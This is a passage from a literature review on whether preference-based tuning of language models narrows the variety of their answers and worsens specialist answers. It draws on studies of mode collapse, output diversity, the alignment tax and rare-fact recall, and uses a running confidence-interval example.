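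But a positive probability can be too small to matter. S keeps about 4% of the probability at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it would appear about once in 2.6 trillion answers. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weight approaches zero. The theorem and GX-Chen and colleagues can both be right, because the theorem rules out a probability of zero at the exact optimum, while GX-Chen and colleagues describe where most of the probability goes.

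### Automatic checks and limited models

Verifiable rewards avoid the raters' mistakes, but a model trained on them can still concentrate on a few answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses rewards where a program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without a penalty, a model that always repeats one right answer scores as well as one that gives many different right answers, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety.

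A small KL penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the right ones kept in their original proportions. Suppose a script rejects G but accepts both S and the Wilson interval, another standard method, which here runs from 0 to about 16%. If the reference model gives G 60% of the time, S 30% and Wilson 10%, the filtered model never gives G, and it gives S 75% of the time and Wilson 25%.

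Real models may be unable to reach this target. Dymetman compares two candidate models by taking the difference in their share of right answers and subtracting β times the difference in their KL divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.01, a gain of one percentage point in correctness offsets one unit of extra divergence. Training therefore pushes toward whichever reachable model is most often right, even if it gives a very narrow range of answers. The most accurate models tend to be narrow because memorising one right answer only requires the correct next token at each step, while keeping every right answer in its old proportion requires the model to coordinate its probabilities wherever answers branch. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a proof.

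A small model illustrates this. It writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the sequence counts as right if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are right. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't reliably match the third to the first, but it can learn to repeat the same symbol. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output was 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% was 000 alone. The filtered model would have produced the six right sequences that mix symbols, such as 010, about 49% of the time.

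Dymetman stresses that the same limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model. But the closest alternative he calculated, measured by forward KL divergence, was right only about 39% of the time. The collapsed version would be better for someone who needs one correct answer, but it might not be for someone who takes many attempts at a hard problem. He cites several studies in which training on verifiable rewards raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed but lowered the chance that at least one of many would, sometimes below the base model's.

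### Head starts during training

Even a model that can represent the target may not reach it. Dymetman repeated the exercise with a model that could take both earlier symbols into account, and at small β it still collapsed. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the probabilities change during training. For two answers i and j, under idealised training without a KL penalty, they derive:

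d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here p is an answer's current probability, and its advantage a is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Because each advantage is multiplied by a probability, the update is larger for an answer that the model already gives often than for a rarer one with the same advantage. In the example with the script, the average reward starts at 0.4, so S and Wilson both have an advantage of 0.6. Multiplying by their probabilities gives 0.18 for S and 0.06 for Wilson. The ratio of S to Wilson therefore rises above three to one even though both earn the same reward, whereas the filtered model would keep it at three to one.

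Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximises expected reward. However, the drift slows as G disappears, because the advantage of the right answers equals G's remaining share. A KL penalty also counteracts the drift. They acknowledge this, but think developers must tune the penalty carefully to hold off the collapse.

A head start can also delay a better answer, which matters more for specialist questions. Suppose a common answer has a probability of 60% and a reward of 0.9, a better answer has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.55. Multiplying each answer's probability by its advantage over that average gives a push of 0.21 for the common answer and 0.0045 for the better one, so the better answer falls further behind at first. It would eventually overtake the common answer, whose advantage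 shrinks toward zero once it dominates, but training may end before then. Sampling makes this more likely because training can't reward an answer it never draws, and if it draws eight answers per prompt, an answer with a 1% probability is missing from 92% of the batches.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the answer's frequency in the batch, which cancels the head start of common answers. They tested this on grids with several equally good regions, where the ideal was to visit each place in proportion to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid, the distance from that ideal fell from 0.028 under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to 0.003 under their method. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. If the reward is faulty, producing G and S in proportion to it would still give plenty of G.

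### When concentration helps

If only the two specialists had rated the answers, S would have received 95% of the picks and a reward 2.94 higher than G's. At β = 1, the tuned model would give S 93% of the time, even though the reference model prefers G. At β = 0.1, the same process that made the useless interval G nearly certain would have produced it only about once in four trillion answers.

The correct answer can benefit from a smaller lead. If the non-specialists in the full panel choose G only 59% of the time, S wins with about 52% of all picks. At β = 1, the reference model's tendency to answer G still keeps G ahead, with 58% of the tuned model's answers. At β = 0.1, the raters' slight preference outweighs that tendency, and S gets 58%. The stronger penalty makes the wrong interval the more common answer here without making the answers more varied, since the split is 58 to 42 either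 way.

Optimisation can therefore turn a modest lead among raters into a large one in the model's answers, as the fourth step of the complaint claims. Whether specialist answers suffer depends on which answer the reward favours, which in turn depends on who the raters are, what they notice and how the developer combines their choices. If the reward favours a correct answer, giving that answer almost every time does harm only when the user needs more than one. For example, a statistician who wants to compare interval methods would miss one if the model always gave her the exact interval and never mentioned Wilson's.

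## How far tuned models have been found to converge

In the confidence-interval example, tuning at β = 0.1 raises the share of G, the textbook formula, from 60% to 96%. Researchers often express a change like this using the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. Here it falls from 1.96 to 1.18. It would also have fallen to 1.18 if S, the exact interval, had reached 96% instead, so the measure shows that one answer has become dominant but not whether that answer is popular or correct.

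Studies mostly agree that tuned models give less varied answers than the models they started from. They provide much weaker evidence that human preferences cause this, or that models converge on popular content. Many researchers have measured how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary, and some have measured how closely different models resemble one another, but few have checked whether the answers that remain after tuning are popular with raters, with people in general or in published text.

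### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made one of the first careful comparisons of output diversity with and without RLHF. They trained two versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. One had only SFT, and the other had SFT followed by RLHF, with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each version and measured how much those 16 differed.

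Researchers measured variety in the wording of model-written summaries by counting distinct words and phrases. To measure variety in meaning, they converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and calculated how far apart the embeddings were. They also had a model judge whether sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted each other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) substantially reduced the variety in wording and the distance between embeddings, but made no meaningful difference to how often the summaries contradicted each other.

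The RLHF version was less varied than the SFT version, but GPT-4 judged it better on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither version had trained on. In a separate test of following instructions, an RLHF model also did much better than its SFT counterpart on multi-step requests unlike those in its training data.

People made the comparisons used to train the reward model, so this is fairly direct evidence that RLHF on human judgements can narrow a model's output. But the raters' preferences may not be the only cause. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, the summaries became worse and even less varied. A stronger penalty should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT version, so these runs had probably not reached their target.

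The researchers also saw no meaningful loss of variety on the instruction-following task, where the answers are longer and more like a chatbot's, but they suspect their measures work poorly on long texts. They also did not examine what the summaries converged on, so sixteen similar summaries could all make the point most readers would pick out or all make an unusual one.

### The stage at which variety disappears

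The Allen Institute for AI released a copy of its open Olmo 3 models after each training stage, so researchers can see when variety in the models' answers disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

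The models belong to three lines with the same base model. Those in the Think line reason at length before answering, and those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance between embeddings, in percentage points of the base model's level:

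| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety before any training on preference comparisons. DPO then removed only 4 of the remaining 38 points, about a tenth, partly because little variety was left. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third. The Instruct line's loss at SFT is a net figure, because that line started from the Think model after SFT, and further SFT on new examples restored some of the variety that model had lost.

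Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to their training examples. The Think model was trained on about 2.3 million answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, since SFT teaches a model to reproduce the range of answers in its training examples. But the two lines also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the number of sources while holding those differences fixed.

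Human raters' taste for familiar text can't explain the loss at DPO either, because the DPO pairs came from Delta Learning rather than human ratings. This method treats a stronger model's answer as preferred and a weaker model's as rejected. The Instruct line added pairs judged by a GPT model, which may have picked up human tastes from its own training, but any such influence is indirect. Someone who blames a chatbot's repetition on the people who rated its answers may therefore be blaming the wrong stage of training.

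The loss at SFT still matters for preference-based tuning, because it can leave a specialist's answer rare in the reference model.

The Olmo models also show how much the result depends on the measure. In story writing, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final version, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would conclude that training had made the stories more diverse.

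When the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first, the answers remained about as similar to one another as before, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 32 points on harder geometry problems. The continued similarity suggests that the loss of variety comes from what the models have learned and not from the format of their answers.

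The models with more varied output did not give better answers. A language model used as a judge rated the final Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the RL-Zero models' stories only about half the time. The RL-Zero models also solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of a base model's variety may therefore not be useful.

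### Fewer mistakes or fewer right answers

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become less varied, because wrong answers differ from right ones and often from each other. To separate this harmless loss from true narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones, using six tasks where a program can check the answers. If variety also falls among the correct answers, the model has truly narrowed.

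On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained when the researchers looked only at correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics problems, 38% on MBPP (short Python tasks) and less than 10% on HumanEval (also programming tasks). Errors therefore made up nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval, but only a minority of the variety lost on IFEval.

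However, IFEval is a poor guide to questions with one right answer, because it checks constraints on an answer's form and leaves much of the content open, so many different texts can be correct. The mathematics results are closer to the confidence-interval example, but the models had little variety to lose there. The base model's correct answers amounted to only about 1.7 effectively different ones, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the tuned models on most of the checkable tasks.

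Variety can still help when a question has one right answer, because a user or program can ask several times and take the most common reply. This raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24%, since its mistakes were scattered and its correct answers agreed. It raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4%, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical. But Think was right on the first attempt 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model.

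Taking the most common reply lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because that reply tended to be the misconception. This fits the complaint that models repeat popular errors. However, the base model had the same problem, so preference-based tuning did not create it.

In the confidence-interval example, a user who asks the reference model five times has a 92% chance of seeing the exact interval at least once. After tuning at β = 0.1, the chance falls to about 18%. Seeing two incompatible intervals would warn her to check, even though she may not know which one to trust.

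### Comparisons with people

A tuned model can be less varied than its base model and still be at least as varied as people. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) examined whether models can reproduce the differences between individuals. They asked models to name the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk". Each model simulated 150 people, each giving two answers per word. Among real people, two answers from one person are usually closer than answers from different people, because each person has their own associations. In a second task, the researchers asked the models which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

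None of the ten models that Murthy and colleagues tested produced simulated people who differed from one another nearly as much as real people do, whether the researchers created them by adding randomness or by describing a person in the prompt. The simulated people generally differed less in models with preference-based tuning than in their counterparts without it. In four of the five pairs, though, the preferences came from AI judges. The fifth tuned model, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human feedback, but the researchers compared it with a base model, so the difference could also be due to supervised fine-tuning.

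Questions about colour associations and opinions of politicians have no right answers, so these results matter mainly to researchers who want to use models in place of survey respondents. A statistician asking about an interval doesn't need a model to reproduce how people differ.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that models can also be more varied than people. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same question are identical, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers match each other more often than people's do.

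On three large opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the researchers used the similarity between programs instead of exact matches, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Models with ratios below 1 wrote programs that were more varied than people's accepted solutions, although mistakes may account for part of that extra variety.

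SFT on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 in both settings, whether the model had started out too uniform or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's, their probabilities of repetition differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q). With a divergence of 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. SFT on enough human answers shrinks this divergence if the model can learn the human distribution. Preference-based tuning moves the model toward a different distribution, which depends on the rewards, so more preference data won't necessarily bring the model's variety closer to the human level.

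A model can have a ratio of 1 and still answer differently from people. Suppose 80% of people choose one of two survey answers and 20% choose the other. Two random respondents then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that chooses the minority's answer 80% of the time repeats itself with the same probability, so its ratio is 1. The measure would therefore not detect the loss of either a popular or a specialist answer.

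### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that asking several models instead of one may not add much variety, because different models may favour similar answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had each of 25 models answer each request 50 times. They compared the answers using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated texts.

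The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success. In the best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time. When the researchers plotted the answers' embeddings in two dimensions, most fell into two groups, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

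Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many other images appeared rarely. (The shares add to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied from 43 of the models in their own study, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

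This corrects the claim that the answers form two groups, but the answers were still mostly alike. Among those that used a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. The less common metaphors came largely from five models that often offered several options. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the original claim, since it was among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

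The more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues compare the similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher, because they share a subject and often a format. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the reference as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

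Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm decided which ideas were different. Explanations of the textbook formula and the exact interval might score just as high, since both would discuss 20 trials, no successes and a 95% confidence interval.

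Some excess similarity remains. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Models repeat ideas, but people do too, and neither team measured how often people do. Models that constantly use the very old metaphor "time is a river" may be imitating people faithfully or exaggerating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

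The river example is a plausible case of convergence on popular content, which a high similarity score alone can't show because it doesn't identify the content. But the example isn't clear evidence against preference-based tuning, because Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition comes from the original training text, later tuning, memorisation or models learning from one another's output.

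A different prompt can bring out some alternatives, as with the requests for several answers discussed earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for more original metaphors. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

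### Reward models and equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested one way preference-based tuning could contribute to repetition. If people consider several answers equally good but the reward model scores one of them higher, tuning will favour that answer even though people don't prefer it. The researchers collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to 50 open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. They compared these judgements with scores from six reward models and various language models.

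The scores followed the average human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models apply a single standard of quality and do not account for the possibility that several answers are equally good. This agrees with the earlier finding that reward models favour one answer about as strongly when raters are divided as when they agree.

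Part of the drop could be statistical, though. When every answer has nearly the same average rating, small errors in those averages can change the ranking, so even an excellent reward model would match the ranking less well. A better test would measure how far apart the reward models score answers that people rate equally.

A reward model would reduce variety if it favoured well-known ideas, but also if it had an arbitrary preference, such as for longer answers or a particular phrase.

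### Famous physicists and common facts

In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked ten models to write about well-known members of various professions and compared the names the models chose with Wikipedia's lists. In 100 answers about a famous physicist, models named only about 6% of the people on the list, most often Einstein. Across professions, all the models together covered between 2% and 24% of the names.

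The researchers also asked the models to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but in ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's classic proof.

Einstein and Euclid's proof are popular answers in the ordinary sense that many people would expect them. Einstein is a good answer, though, because a request for a famous physicist is a request for a popular choice. The results come from finished models, so they can't show whether Einstein became the default during preference-based tuning or was already the default in the base model.

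Kirsten and colleagues don't argue that a model should always vary its answers. Someone who only wants to know whether there are infinitely many primes needs one valid proof, while a student may learn more from seeing several methods. But when millions of people ask similar questions, repeated answers give the same few examples most of the attention, an effect that no single user sees. In the study, asking for alternatives produced more valid names from every model, but it also produced errors. For one Qwen model, 71% of the names given under repeated requests were invalid.

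The largest study of variety in factual content had more encouraging results. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 instruction-tuned models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They split 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. They calculated the effective number of different claims each model made about a topic, after adjusting the samples so that a model with many rare claims didn't look less diverse than it was.

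The effective number of claims per topic has generally risen from one generation of models to the next, except in the Qwen family. The largest gains came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. However, the top 40 Google results still contained a wider range of claims than any model produced, averaging 3,110 per topic compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Giving models access to search results made their claims more varied, and smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones.

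The rise in the variety of facts is compatible with the repetition that Jiang and colleagues found, because Wright and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts and counted facts. A model can write nearly the same essay each time it gets the same request and still mention different facts when asked for a speech or a summary. The rise is evidence against models steadily converging on a few standard facts. It doesn't show that preference-based tuning is harmless, because all the models had already had some tuning and newer ones differ from older ones in many other ways.

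The study also contains some evidence about popularity. The most common claims about a topic were broad and general, like those in an introduction. Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia. For five countries, the claims reflected the English version more than the local-language version, and the local-language version was not clearly ahead for any country. This may be partly because all the prompts were in English. The base model could also have learned to favor what is common in English-language text without any raters.

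Wright and colleagues did not check whether the models' claims were true, so greater variety in those claims does not show greater knowledge. A model that made up a new claim in every answer would score well. The study also covered only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia page, which excluded the most obscure subjects. The models may therefore have become more varied on topics such as democracy and the Berlin Wall without getting better at questions that only a specialist could judge.

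## Whether answers to specialist questions get worse

Losing variety does not necessarily make a model's answers to specialist questions worse, since someone who asks for a confidence interval, for example, usually needs only one good answer. Published test scores do not show a general decline. Where developers report results for each training stage, preference-based tuning usually raised scores on academic and expert-level exams or left them about the same. The evidence on rare facts and false statements is mixed, with losses in some models and gains in others. The effect on open-ended advice is hardest to assess because specialists have compared finished products rather than the same model before and after tuning.

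### Four ways an answer can be worse

People who say that answers get worse may have any of four problems in mind. In the confidence-interval example, they would look like this:

| Problem | What the user would see | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | No prompt gets the exact interval any more | The right answer vanishes from a large sample of the model's answers, and the model no longer picks it from a list |
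| Knowledge kept but not expressed | The model can give the exact interval but nearly always gives the textbook formula | Accuracy falls when the model answers once, but not when it answers many times and one right answer is enough |
| More confident error | The model used to warn that the formula might fail, and now gives "0 to 0" without comment | On the same questions, false answers become more common or carry fewer warnings |
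| Too general | The model says that the true rate is probably low and that more data would help | Specialists who don't know which model wrote an answer find it less useful |

A multiple-choice exam can detect lost knowledge, but a model that picks the exact interval from four options can still give the textbook formula when a user asks an open question. Only a reader who needs the detail can judge whether an answer is too general, and the same answer may suit another reader.

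To isolate the effect of the preference stage, researchers have to compare the SFT model with the same model immediately after that stage. To find out whether non-specialist raters caused any loss, they also need a second model tuned on specialists' choices.

### The alignment tax

Researchers noticed early on that tuning could weaken some of a model's abilities, and they called this loss the alignment tax. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes it as a drop in performance on other language tasks that accompanies a gain in preference, and traces the idea to three earlier works, including the 2022 paper on InstructGPT.

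The losses researchers measured were mostly in general language skills. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) followed a model during training and found that its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as its reward rose. Its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The paper treats these losses as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. The basic remedies it tested, such as stopping training early, reduced the losses but also the reward.

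This kind of forgetting doesn't depend on who the raters are. Training on comparisons that contain no translations can damage translation even when every rater is a professional translator. A common remedy, which doesn't require changing the raters, is to add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the model for continuing to predict its original training texts well. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives this term as γ · E[log π(x)], averaged over texts x from the original training data, where γ sets how much the term counts. In the study of proxy rewards, a reward that treated different types of question differently also reduced the tax.

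In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored almost the same on a collection of examinations before and after RLHF. This is evidence against large losses of knowledge, but an average over many examinations can hide a loss in one field, and it doesn't show how the model answers open questions.

### Scores after each stage

The more recent reports *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) give scores after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Three of their tests bear on specialist knowledge. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. GPQA contains very hard multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. PopQA asks for short facts, many of which rarely appear in text. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in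 that order.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 31.9 → 31.2 → 35.7 | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 43.3 → 48.0 → 48.0 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 | – | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 55.7 → 57.6 → 58.1 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 |

DPO raised MMLU scores by 2 to 4 points in the three Tülu models and made no difference to Olmo's. On GPQA, the 70B Tülu model gained almost 5 points. The GPQA changes in the 8B model and in Olmo are too small to interpret. When Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each, the standard deviation of a model's GPQA score was typically about 1.5 points, so two runs of the same model can easily differ by 2 points.

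PopQA scores are much more stable, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 points in the same check. Evaluation noise is therefore unlikely to explain Olmo's gain of 3.9 points at the DPO stage or its loss of 5.1 points during the reinforcement learning that followed. When the developers continued that last stage for about three times as many steps, the score fell further, to 30.9. Olmo's clearest loss of rare facts came after the preference stage, in training that combined automatic checks with rewards for general chat. The 70B Tülu model, by contrast, lost 2.3 points on PopQA during DPO, even though its average over all tests rose from 72.6 to 76.2.

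These developers also chose their training data partly by such scores. The Tülu team used MMLU and PopQA during development to decide which comparisons to include, so they would probably have dropped any dataset that badly lowered either score. They didn't look at GPQA until later, which makes it the fairer test. The results show that a careful developer can use preference-based tuning without the model losing much of the knowledge that exams test, but a less careful one might not.

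Most importantly, the results can't show how non-specialist raters affect a model, because Tülu's developers generated synthetic comparisons and Olmo's comparisons didn't come from human ratings either. The results test whether training on comparisons damages knowledge in general, and on this evidence it usually doesn't.

### Rare facts

Much specialist knowledge rarely appears in general text, so a loss of rare facts would be a plausible sign of the harm critics describe. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare knowledge, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) state that RLHF weakens such knowledge, an effect known as an alignment tax. They give three reasons. Reward models learn mainly from common subjects. Tuned models hedge on obscure questions, decline to answer them, or answer in a generic style that leaves out rare details. Heavy tuning also makes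 a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy on rare facts.

The survey gives no measurements for these claims and relies on seven earlier works. For the first claim, it cites the InstructGPT paper, a survey of problems with RLHF, and an analysis by Xiao and colleagues of minority preferences among raters. For the second, it cites Bai and colleagues' account of training an assistant and a study by Kirk and colleagues, who measured how varied a model's summaries were and how well it handled unfamiliar inputs. For the third, it cites a paper on instruction tuning with GPT-4 and *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, whose reported losses were in translation, reading comprehension and common sense. Measuring variety in summaries or skill in translation is a poor substitute for testing knowledge of rare facts, so the claim is a sensible hypothesis that the citations don't establish.

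Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *PretrainRL*. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on PopQA and on a second set of facts from Wikidata, a public database. They recorded whether the model's answer was correct and whether the correct answer was among its 50 most probable candidates. The second measure helps to separate lost knowledge from knowledge that the model retains but doesn't output.

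| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA: answer correct | 13.1% | 10.7% |
| PopQA: correct answer among 50 candidates | 31.6% | 24.1% |
| Wikidata: answer correct | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| Wikidata: correct answer among 50 candidates | 67.0% | 55.2% |

The tuned model did worse on all four measures. On PopQA, the share of questions with no correct answer among the 50 candidates rose from 68% to 76%. This suggests lost knowledge, but the share could also rise if the tuned model filled much of the list with rewordings of one answer and pushed the correct one out. The comparison also doesn't show which stage of training caused the decline, because the tuned model had been through all of its later training, not just a preference stage.

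Much of the knowledge in both versions went unexpressed. The base model had the right answer among its candidates for nearly a third of the PopQA questions but ranked it first for only 13%. When the researchers asked what the town of Yungay is the capital of, the right answer (Yungay Province) ranked 29th, with a probability of about 6 in 10³³, so a user would be very unlikely to see it even after asking many times.

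Liu and colleagues blame the original training text for this. If sentences about one brand's red shoes are a thousand times more common than sentences about another brand's blue shoes, a model can predict most of the text well by linking "shoes" with "red" and ignoring the brand. It then gives the popular answer for both brands. Critics of preference-based tuning describe a very similar problem, but this one arises before any rater has compared two answers.

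### When the comparisons are all correct

Preference training might still make the problem worse, and the same paper shows that this can happen even when raters make no mistakes. The researchers trained base models with ordinary DPO on pairs in which the true fact always beat a popular wrong answer, as it would if a perfect specialist rated every pair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

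| Model | PopQA | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1 → 9.7 | 20.7 → 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 → 13.1 | 24.0 → 38.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7 → 15.7 | 27.6 → 54.4 |

Accuracy rose sharply on the Wikidata facts but fell on PopQA in all three models, even though the researchers had built the training pairs from PopQA's own facts. Their explanation is that when the true answer starts with a very low probability, DPO mostly lowers the probability of the wrong answer and doesn't raise that of the true one.

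The DPO formula allows this because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose a model gives the true answer 0.1% of the time and a popular wrong answer 30% of the time. After training, it gives the true answer 0.05% of the time and the wrong one 0.3%. The true answer's log-probability has changed by ln(0.5), or −0.7, and the wrong answer's by ln(0.01), or −4.6. The gap between them has moved by 3.9 in the true answer's favor, which lowers the DPO loss even though the true answer is now half as likely. The probability that both answers lost has gone to answers that weren't in the pair.

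When Liu and colleagues also trained the models to predict the true statements directly, accuracy on PopQA rose to between 38% and 50%. The loss was therefore avoidable, but using specialist raters would not have been enough to prevent it.

These experiments used an unusual form of preference training, on single facts and without SFT first. The facts are also unlike most specialist questions, because anyone with an atlas can check which province Yungay is the capital of, whereas judging an interval method takes training. Conversely, Badhe and colleagues point out that a fact may be rare on the web but basic to a field such as contract law. A specialist in that field could spot a mistake in it without obscure knowledge.

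### Truthfulness and false statements

TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, shows more directly whether tuning makes a model repeat popular errors. Li and colleagues trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. After SFT, they used either RLHF or DPO. They then gave each model 817 questions and asked it to pick the correct answer from four or five options. Accuracy fell by an average of 25%.

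The 25% decline in truthfulness is almost certainly relative, not a drop of 25 percentage points. On a test of moral judgement, Li and colleagues describe a fall in the error rate from 56.8% to an average of 39.3% as a 31% improvement. The fall is 17.5 points, which is 31% of the original rate. If they calculated the truthfulness figure in the same way, a model that had answered 40% of the questions correctly would now answer 30% correctly.

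Most of the decline came during SFT, before RLHF or DPO began. Raters could still have contributed to it, because SFT taught the models to imitate the replies that Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen. But the models may also have become less truthful simply by imitating chatbot replies of that period, whichever ones the workers preferred. Training another copy on the rejected replies would help to distinguish these explanations.

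Other results give reason to doubt Li and colleagues' expectation that larger models will show similar trends, at least for truthfulness. DPO raised Tülu 3's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1 in the 8B model and from 55.7 to 67.9 in the 70B model. Those models were trained on synthetic comparisons, so human raters could still explain the decline that Li and colleagues found. But Bai and colleagues used judgements from the same crowdworkers as Li and colleagues, and found that RLHF made their larger models more truthful. Non-specialist raters therefore don't always push a model toward popular misconceptions, and the small size of Li and colleagues' models may have contributed to the decline.

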